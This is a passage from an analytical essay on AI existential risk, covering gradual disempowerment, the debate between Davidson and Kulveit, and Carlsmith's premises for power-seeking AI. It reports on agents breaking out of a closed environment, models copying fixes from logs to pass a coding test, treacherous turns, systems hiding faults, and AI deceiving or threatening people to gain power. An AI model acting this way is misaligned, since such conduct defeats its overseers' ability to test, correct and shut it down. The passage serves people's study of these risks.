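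Losing power is also different from losing jobs. A dictatorship could take power from people who all have jobs, and citizens of a democracy could keep power while living on dividends. But losing their jobs would remove one of people's defences against losing power. The literature on gradual disempowerment covers how they might then lose the others.

### Vardi and Shapira on doom

Shapira introduces Vardi as someone who thinks AI is an existential threat "to our jobs". Vardi himself says people are not doomed but screwed. When Shapira presses him for numbers, he puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 below 1% and the chance of being "screwed" at about 50%, though he says such numbers come out of thin air. Shapira puts the chance of doom by 2050, meaning the permanent end of the species, at 50%.

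Vardi fears that people will lose both income and purpose. He believes people lose their sense of value when they lose their jobs, and he doubts that the unemployed will all turn to poetry and art. He says many jobless working-age men play video games. He also thinks life without challenges is meaningless, and he refuses to write with AI because he finds out what he thinks by writing.

Shapira, a software engineer, expects machines to take every job, including his own, and Vardi accepts that they could match people at everything by 2050 or 2070. They disagree, though, about whether people will keep such machines under control. Vardi points to nuclear weapons, which people have so far contained with treaties and with rules that require two people to launch a missile. He thinks nobody would build a data centre that would obey an order to kill everyone. Shapira asks what would happen if someone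 built one anyway and a hacker gave the order.

Vardi doesn't say how likely the machines would be to succeed, so his low figure depends heavily on people never building such a system or always protecting it. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to be less confident of that, since the agents got out of an environment their developers had meant to keep closed.

Vardi's main scenario isn't existential in the strict sense, because he expects humanity to survive it and doesn't argue that the damage would be permanent. He comes closer when he says he worries less about AI than about a few very rich people who use it to become richer and whom society can't restrain. If society could never restrain them, the harm might be permanent.

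Vardi nevertheless signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He says he signed because he wanted society to have some control over the technology, though he didn't agree with every line. Signing the statement therefore doesn't prove that someone expects extinction.

### Classification and distraction

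The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts economic displacement and existential risk in different categories. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classifies loss of control as a malfunction, and labour market effects and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks.

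These categories group harms by how they arise, not by severity. A systemic risk could in principle be existential, and most malfunctions are trivial. The evidence for economic displacement also differs from the evidence for loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the findings on labour as mixed so far. Loss of control would require systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

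Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as job loss and biased software. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

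This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open how the debate affects funding and regulators' attention. Even if the public worries about both problems, a government office with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to each.

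*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges another version of the objection, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear attracted investment, critics would still have to show that the money made it harder to deal with present harms.

### What each harm calls for

When one occupation disappears, governments can help with income support and retraining. If machines take over most office work, retraining is less reliable because it is unclear which skills will last. Restrepo expects a gradual transition if computing power is scarce. If it is plentiful, each new algorithm could replace people as soon as it works, and wages for their skill could drop suddenly. Insurance against a sudden loss of income would then be more useful than training in another skill that might soon be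 automated too.

Restrepo mentions two options for an economy in which machines do nearly everything: a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Korinek and Suh consider slowing automation down. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation alone for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. Letting the machines work and sharing the proceeds would sacrifice far less output, but people who couldn't trust the sharing to continue might reasonably prefer to stay poorer and remain needed.

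The danger of losing control over AI systems calls for different measures than job loss does, such as testing systems before release, limiting what they can access and ensuring that people can shut them down. These measures have to come first because people cannot be compensated for extinction. Most help for displaced workers can wait until the losses appear, but people would be wise to secure a legal claim to capital income, and the means to enforce it, while employers and governments still need their work.

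## Gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state

A legal claim to income is worth only as much as the courts, police and officials who enforce it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, and that AI could remove this need without anybody planning it. They published the paper in January 2025 and presented a version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Their argument has six steps:

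1. Economies, governments and other large institutions serve human interests fairly well on the whole.
2. Votes and consumers' choices help to keep them that way, and so does their dependence on human work and thought.
3. Institutions that rely on AI instead of people will serve people less well.
4. AI systems may pursue the aims they are given more ruthlessly than employees would, which makes the problem worse.
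5. When one institution stops serving people, others become more likely to stop too.
6. People could lose their influence for good and, in the extreme case, die out.

Governments start wars and companies pollute rivers, but the first step is only that people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived under these institutions.

The second step covers two kinds of control. People vote and shop to get what they want, but they also limit what institutions can do because institutions need them. A government that wants to round up its opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists and police officers to make the arrests. It has to keep enough of them willing, even though few of them think of themselves as a check on power.

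*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might give up this control. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI traders beat human traders, and a politician's AI advisers help her win elections. The firm and the politician gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price collapses, because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they don't understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. At each stage, the people who hand over decisions have a good reason to do so.

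Kulveit and colleagues call the end state existential because they expect the loss of influence to be global and permanent. People also need a large share of the world's resources to live well, and institutions that no longer depended on them might put land and energy to other uses until people could not survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss as permanent only if surviving humans have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it.

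These conditions cover scope and permanence but not severity. 80,000 Hours points out that some futures without human control could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent machines. Others could lose most of their value, for example if systems without conscious experience replaced people.

### Economy: wages and the power to refuse

Losing a wage also means losing the power to withhold work. Suppose a government collects 100 a year in revenue, 60 of which depends on its citizens' work, and they demand a reform that would cost it 10. A long general strike could cost the government up to 60, so it would do better to give in. If machines produce nearly everything and only 5 depends on human work, the government would save money by refusing. This invented example leaves out elections, but it shows how citizens could lose a dispute they would once have won.

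Some governments already depend little on what most of their citizens produce. Rentier states get most of their income from a resource such as oil, so their rulers have less reason to look after people whose work they don't need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that relies on AI revenue to a rentier state. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists describe in some oil-rich countries.

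The comparison with oil states is better evidence that citizens would lose their political voice than that they would become poor. The token-tax paper wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. But a fully automated state would depend on its citizens even less than oil states do, because oil states still need human soldiers, police officers and clerks.

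The paper proposes that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, before they lose their incentive to help citizens. However, a state that relied on token taxes would also be a kind of rentier state. The tax would protect people only if they also had a claim to the revenue, and if later governments couldn't easily cancel that claim.

People influence the economy by spending as well as by working. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that leads from widespread use of AI to the loss of paid jobs, and then to people who can't afford to survive. The last step follows only if they have no other income, such as government benefits. But companies have less reason to make what people need when those people have less to spend.

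*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a scenario set around 2049 to describe how humans might lose influence without a crisis. AI systems direct investment towards their own infrastructure, and industries that serve people run short of capital. Governments keep rescuing whichever industry is visibly collapsing, so they never deal with the slow decline behind the emergencies. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but governments do often neglect slow problems for urgent ones.

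### Culture: who makes it and who chooses it

AI writing and music matter most to the cultural part of the argument. Songs, novels and news reports help shape what people want, and until recently only people made them. If AI makes most of them, the ideas that spread may be those that best hold attention or suit the companies that run the AI.

So far, the supply of AI music has grown much faster than its popularity. On Deezer, AI tracks made up a far larger share of uploads than of streams, partly because new tracks compete with decades of older recordings. Deezer also chooses not to recommend AI tracks, which shows that a company can decide how much influence they have. A company that earned more from them might choose to recommend them.

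Machines could also make culture more uniform. The detection program Pangram recognised as machine-written nearly all the literary excerpts that prompted models produced in imitation of 50 different authors, so the models must have left similar traces in most of them. It recognised hardly any from fine-tuned models, which suggests that the sameness comes largely from how people use the models, although most people will probably not fine-tune them. After AlphaGo, professional Go players began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game, which suggests that people can also learn from a machine without copying it.

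A less obvious danger is that harmful ideas might stop being self-limiting. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves lost out to others or died out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would disappear once machines did the work. A community could then adopt ideas that were terrible for its members and still grow richer and more powerful. The argument requires machines that can support an entire society, not just write good novels.

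*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence begins in culture, because people draw on culture for the values they govern by. In its account, bad values lead to bad politics, which leads to bad regulation, faster adoption of AI and still worse values. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted election results, but it cites only one work from 2014, which is very weak support for such a large causal claim.

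People might also resist. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because few writers who flattered aristocrats were as witty. AI could make wit plentiful. If supporters of human control paid for just 1% of the machines that produce culture, they might still make enough excellent work to fill people's time. People who preferred that work could choose it only if they could find it, so the owners of recommendation systems would have a great deal of power even if good work was abundant.

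### The state: taxes, administration and force

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, administer laws and use force. Machines could take over these roles at different times, and AI systems that write and program well are most immediately useful in administration. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to remain nominally in charge while AI systems recommend, draft and interpret laws. Officials might come to see human decisions as inefficient or a security risk. In Sahoo's scenario, elections still take place, but representatives ratify recommendations that people can't understand.

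Votes may protect people less than they seem to. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded in 2014 that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. That interpretation is disputable, but if it is right, ordinary people owe some of what they get from governments to their usefulness rather than their votes.

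In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave monarchs as an example of rulers who kept their titles but lost their power. English kings once had absolute power, and aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went to others. Duvenaud argued that owning almost everything at the start doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth created later.

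A commenter on the blog post objects that kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to their predecessors. This history, if it is the right comparison, looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual loss. Aristocrats are a better example for Duvenaud, because new sources of wealth could make land less important without anyone attacking its owners.

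### When one loss causes another

Rich people pay for media and political campaigns, culture changes how people vote, and governments decide who may own what. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one system could therefore cause losses in the others, which could then deepen the first. Whether the losses would grow without limit depends on how much further loss each one causes.

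Suppose people lose 5% of their influence over the economy. The effects pass through culture and politics and return as a further economic loss *r* times as large, which does the same again. The total is

5 + 5*r* + 5*r*² + … = 5 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is between −1 and 1. With an *r* of 0.5, the total loss is 10%, and with 0.9 it is 50%. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. But if people respond to each loss by winning back half of it, *r* is −0.5 and the final loss is only about 3.3%.

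Nobody has measured *r*, and it need not stay constant. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. The three systems could just as well stabilize one another. For example, voters who are still rich and well informed can elect a government that protects their wealth and their sources of information. We can't tell which effect is stronger just from knowing that the systems influence one another.

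However, the loss of human labour could weaken the corrective effects. People can win back their position by striking if governments need their labour, but otherwise they have to rely on votes, property or force. So *r* might be negative today and positive in a fully automated economy, in which case past corrections would be a poor guide to what would happen then.

### Collapse without a plan

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another way an existential catastrophe could develop slowly, called accumulative risk. Many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe.

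Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, if a cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, people who had savings and trusted their government could get through a few weeks without power. The attack could be much worse if people had already lost their incomes, believed no official announcement and couldn't reliably tell real messages from fake ones.

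| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it develops | A very powerful AI system acts on a large scale | Smaller harms weaken society | Institutions come to rely on machines instead of people |
| What makes it a catastrophe | An abrupt, overwhelming event | A trigger that causes collapse | People can no longer regain their influence |
| Condition of institutions | Destroyed or beyond human control | Collapsed | Still working, but not for people |

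Gradual disempowerment can happen without societal collapse. Factories could run perfectly and governments could keep order while people had no say in what either did. Disempowerment and collapse could also combine, since people who have lost influence may be unable to repair the damage that makes a society fragile.

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Her accumulative scenario has a trigger that could count as such a moment, although most of the damage happens before it. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious decisive moment. Historians might later identify a year after which recovery was unrealistic, but that year could pass without anyone noticing.

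Slowness is a weak reason to exclude gradual loss of influence from existential threats. Greaves's expected-value measure works just as well for a process that lasts fifty years as for one that lasts a day. If two processes leave humanity with equally bad prospects, it would be strange to call only the faster one existential.

### Owners who still have control

The strongest objections concern who would be in charge. In the blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, accepts that people may earn no wages but asks why AI systems would own anything. If machines earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI systems invest it for them. Even if machines were paid, competition between them might push their wages down, or governments could tax those wages heavily.

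Davidson concludes that power would become concentrated among a few people rather than slip away from humanity as a whole. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies are a small group with strong reasons to keep control. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, these leaders can ask them for truthful advice about whether they are about to lose power, and then agree to prevent it. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

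Kulveit answered that "aligned" is too vague unless we specify to whom. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case presidents and ministers could end up approving decisions they hadn't really made. Or it might obey the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. He compared the first case to the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name although the king has hardly any say in how it is spent.

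Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why a system that served the state wouldn't follow the state's formal aim of protecting its people. In Kulveit's example, Parliament took over the king's power to tax and spend. This shows that a formal owner can lose control of an institution, but not that everyone can, because Parliament consists of people. Davidson therefore has the better argument about total disempowerment, but people outside the group that keeps control could still lose their influence.

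Like the dictatorship Greaves discusses, such a concentration of power would be existential if it permanently destroyed most of the future's value. It might not be existential if the owners shared generously, but most of humanity could lose its influence either way.

Property is also less secure for people who can't work. Kulveit argues that investments and transfers depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more once they lost their wages. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. Losing wages may not increase that dependence, but it makes a single failure more harmful. As someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

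One of Davidson's suggestions is for the state to tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without depending on a government's goodwill for a new transfer every year. The scheme would still fail if a later government confiscated the investments.

### Consumers who choose badly, and machines that let them

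Davidson also expects consumers to keep culture under control. Machines may produce the films and songs, but people with money will decide what to buy. Those who choose addictive rubbish will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are flourishing. Firms should then have an incentive to sell AI that is good for its users.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely creates them. He points to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing debate on American social media and even, he says, Elon Musk. So wealth doesn't stop people from adopting ideas that others supply. Davidson answers that people would still own the machines that produce the culture. But owners who want to maximise sales may not care whether customers' tastes are good for them.

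Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own position. In his scenario, AI companies compete by selling assistants that flatter their users. People prefer not to hear that their choices are wasting humanity's future, so companies stop offering truthful answers on that subject. Users come to believe whatever justifies their choices, for example that the distant future doesn't matter or that machines deserve to inherit the world. A minority still asks for the truth and invests carefully, but its share of wealth shrinks.

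The machines in this scenario don't try to seize power. In the version Davidson finds most coherent, they are still misaligned, because they take most of the resources for purposes that have no value to people. He also considered a version in which alignment is solved but companies choose not to make their systems truthful because there is little demand for the truth. He found both versions more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on this scale was unlikely.

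*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if they know how to build AI systems that they can shut down, and even if those systems do roughly what their owners want and generally don't try to gain power. Being able to shut down a system is of limited use if everyone who could do so has a reason to keep it running.

Much of the dispute over whether the argument depends on AI being misaligned therefore comes from the meaning of "aligned". If it means only that an assistant does what its user asks, an assistant that respects someone's wish not to think about the future is aligned. If it means that AI reliably helps people get what they would want after careful thought, the argument becomes much weaker, because such systems would warn people in time and help them agree on a response. One of the main reasons 80,000 Hours gives for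 not treating the problem as urgent is the hope that advanced AI would solve it in this way.

### Resistance and competition

A slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Davidson considers this a reason to leave much of the work on this problem until later, when people will know more and have better AI to help them. Jedlička expects organised conflict long before people lose control. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained for protection against AI in 2023. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those earlier workers.

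Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their example shows that people resist but not that resistance succeeds. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less likely. A country that kept people in control could show others how to do it.

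Competition could weaken both forms of protection. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One supervises its AI systems closely and grows by 5% a year, while the other lets them run freely and grows by 10%. After 50 years, the cautious group is more than 11 times as rich as it was, but its share of the two groups' wealth has fallen from 50% to about 9%. Its members might feel better off every year and see no emergency. The example assumes that supervision halves the growth rate for all 50 years and that no disaster sets the less cautious group back.

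Leaders may also understand the danger and accept it. Another co-author of the paper replied to Davidson that someone might happily be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Each person who makes that choice puts pressure on rivals to do the same. Leaders who want to stop the race must also agree on how to divide the benefits of stopping. Davidson thinks a few countries and companies could manage this, particularly with AI to help. That seems too confident, because rivals can agree that a race is dangerous and still not trust each other's promises. But it is equally hard to be confident that they would keep failing to reach a deal for decades as the danger became clearer.

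### Trying to measure influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers track how much influence people and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics. No single measure would be enough to show this. Labour's share of income is one possible measure, but it can fall while people keep political power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a great deal. The scale doesn't show how that influence is distributed. The average would be 0.1 if everyone kept a tenth of their present influence, but also if a tenth of the population kept all of theirs and everyone else had none. Davidson and Kulveit disagree largely about which of these futures to expect, so an average can't resolve their disagreement.

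*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI, and relates the result to older theories of power. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl measured one person's power over another by how much it changes what the other does. The model represents this as how far the person complies with the AI's advice. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a second kind of power in 1962. The model represents it as how much the AI's advice narrows the range of outcomes the person can guarantee.

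The model leaves out a third kind of power, the power to shape what people want, which the sociologist Steven Lukes described in 1974. People under it have no complaint, because they want what the powerful want them to want. But Kulveit fears that machine-made culture will shape people's wants in this way. The model therefore works better for a person who gives in to advice than for one whose wishes the advice has changed.

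*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use language models and explains how individual cases might add up. If teams of people and AI work faster and more cheaply than people alone, but produce work that expresses different values, they will win more customers, and a growing share of important economic and cultural work will reflect those values. The paper distinguishes this from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so finding disempowerment in conversations would not prove that society is on the way to losing control.

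### What creative machines could do by themselves

Machines that write, compose and program as well as people could already cause part of this loss of influence. They could supply most new songs and articles, draft laws, run large parts of an administration and write software that officials don't understand. Every voter could also have an AI adviser that flatters them. Together, these changes could cost a society some of its ability to govern itself even if most people still had jobs, particularly if a few companies controlled what the machines produced.

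The rest of the process needs far more capable machines, or at least a far wider range of them. Even when machines write all the novels and most of the code, nurses, builders, farmers and electricians can still strike and still pay taxes. A government also needs human soldiers and police officers until machines can replace them. Cultures that harm their own members have been limited by their need for those members' work, and that limit disappears only when a society can feed, defend and maintain itself without human work.

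Better software could help engineers build machines that do the work AI cannot yet do, but the harm would then come from what those machines could do, not from AI matching the skill of writers, musicians and programmers. Until machines can replace nearly all human work, people who lose influence over their culture or government can still refuse to cooperate, which gives them a realistic chance of winning that influence back.

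## Takeover and misuse: the mainstream arguments and the skills they depend on

People can refuse to work for a government that still needs them, but refusing would not stop an AI system that could achieve its goals without human help. The best-known warnings about AI concern such systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used an open letter to ask AI companies to pause their largest experiments. In the letter, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two months later hundreds of prominent people, including Vardi, signed the one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

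The letter's question covers the eclipse of humanity that Hofstadter describes as well as a violent end. The statement mentions only extinction. The arguments behind it concern takeover by AI systems and misuse by people, and have little to do with art.

### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

The usual argument that AI could take over begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Kasirzadeh finds this worry in Samuel Butler's writing as early as 1863, and later in Alan Turing's and Norbert Wiener's. The modern argument rests on two theses that Bostrom set out.

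According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing but would not give it the goal of winning. The thesis is only about what is possible. In practice, intelligent systems might still tend towards certain goals, and developers greatly influence which ones.

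According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to similar sub-goals. Whatever its goal, a machine is almost always more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Two thought experiments describe machines that pursue these sub-goals without malice toward anyone. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh also describes a version that textbooks credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove a theorem.

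Both stories also assume that the machine is capable enough to overcome human resistance. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with fallout from a nuclear accident, which is hard to contain but doesn't try to spread.

Some writers support the argument with an analogy: humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and a more intelligent AI could control what happens to humans. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, people decide how to build and train AI, whereas chimpanzees had no part in designing humans.

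Training can still go wrong in ways researchers have already seen on a small scale. Grey and Segerie describe "specification gaming", in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. The models that copied solutions from a project's log in a coding test, instead of working out the repair, did something like this. In a "treacherous turn", which would be much worse, a system would behave well during training and reveal different priorities once it was powerful enough to act on them.

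### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote his report while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He broke the argument into premises and gave each one a probability, so that readers could see exactly where they disagreed with him. His premises concern systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
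- They make plans in pursuit of objectives and carry them out.
- They understand what they could gain by having power over people.

He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
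|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems people deploy do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
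| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thinks a perfectly safe system would be very hard to build, but he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will encounter. Tests should reveal many faults in advance, and companies that release a dangerous product risk lawsuits and public anger. But a system might hide its faults, or a company might release it anyway because a competitor was about to do the same.

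He gives premise 5 a 40% probability because a trillion dollars of damage, about what six storms like Hurricane Katrina would cost, is far from the end of human power. After a disaster on that scale, governments could ban the systems involved and sign treaties. Accidents have led some countries to use less nuclear power, and people have so far held back from cloning humans. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for governments to learn from each accident, or if safe systems cost more and careful companies lost out to careless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until resisting human control was no longer risky.

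The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is what Carlsmith calls a warning shot. The agents broke out to get help with test problems, not to gain power over people, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment, measured in staff weeks, grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after the incident. The incident is some evidence for the kind of fault that premise 4 requires, and OpenAI's response is some evidence for the kind of correction that would make premise 5 false.

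Carlsmith gives the last premise 95% rather than 100% because the machines might create a good future without us. He says that sharing power with conscious, cooperative machines may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them.

### How much the number can bear

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. When he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's whole future (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*). He added that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He acknowledged a conflict of interest because he planned to accept Anthropic shares.

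These figures are subjective estimates. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also has doubts about the whole exercise, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

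Another problem with long chains of premises is that people rarely give any step a probability near 100%, so every extra step makes the product smaller. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, although he admits that he was used to his first answer by then.

A reviewer, Eli, in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, objects that the argument asks how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when it could ask how they might reach a state in which one is very unlikely. The choice makes a big difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safe future requires a reliable method of alignment, no reckless developer and no theft of a dangerous model, and that each has an 80% chance. The chance of all three is

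0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

which leaves a 49% chance of danger. A cautious person who avoids extreme probabilities will therefore get a low risk from a list of things that must go wrong, and a high risk from a list of things that must go right. Neither list is a neutral starting point. Which one fits better depends on whether safety is what happens if nobody does anything special.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as holding that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. El Louadi is a critic, but the book's title supports his summary. In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares put premises 3 to 6 close to 100%, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether anyone builds such an AI. They disagree with Carlsmith mainly over premises 3 and 5, which concern how hard it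 is to make such systems safe in practice and whether people could recover from early failures.

### Which skills the premises need

The tasks that Carlsmith thinks bring power do not include composing music or writing fiction or poetry. The table shows how each premise relates to writing, music and coding.

| Premise | Writing | Music | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | Persuasion is one of the powerful skills | No role | Long projects require planning; coding also speeds up AI research |
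| 2. People want to build them | Some demand | No role | Strong demand for agents that finish long tasks alone |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | Could help a system to pass itself off as safe | No role | Could help a system to cheat in tests |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | Deception and manipulation | No role | Attacks on computer systems |
| 5. People permanently lose power | Winning human helpers and political influence | No role | Attacks on computer systems, and better AI |
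| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | No role | No role | No role |

None of the takeover or misuse arguments depends on AI's ability to compose music. Writing matters because it can persuade. Carlsmith describes a misaligned system that gets people to work for it by paying them, making promises, deceiving them or threatening them, and that sways political debate in its favour. A system could do all of this in flat prose. It could talk an employee into handing over a password even if readers with an MFA preferred Han Kang's writing to its own.

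Coding matters most, because an agent that finishes a long programming project has to plan, notice its mistakes and keep going without supervision. It also has direct access to the computers on which banks, power stations and AI companies depend. But taking power requires much more than coding. Carlsmith also lists coordinating copies of a system, developing new technology and the capacity for destruction. He notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and time, which would slow down even a highly intelligent system.

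The premises also require more than human-level ability. They concern systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, so a machine only as good as a typical professional programmer would not qualify. A company could partly make up for the lower skill by running thousands of copies at once.

The worked example shows how much progress in coding could change the estimate. Suppose recent systems convinced someone that premises 1 and 2 were certain to come true. The product would be

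0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%, roughly double Carlsmith's original figure. No amount of further progress could push it higher through those two premises. It could do so only by changing the others, for example if AI improved so quickly that people had no time to correct their mistakes.

The takeover argument differs most from the claim about creative machines in what makes a skill dangerous. In the takeover argument, the danger depends on what a system can do with the skill, regardless of whether people have the same skill or value having it. A program that could only compose like Chopin would distress Hofstadter but threaten nobody's life. A program that could hack as well as the best attackers would be far more dangerous, even if it could not write a tune, though few people would feel that it had diminished the human spirit.

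### Misuse: when the machine obeys

An AI system that does exactly what its user wants can also cause a disaster if the user intends one. Grey and Segerie argue that with AI, a single motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. Their two main cases are biological weapons, where AI might help design new pathogens, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which AI might automate. They also discuss weapons that select and kill their targets without human approval.

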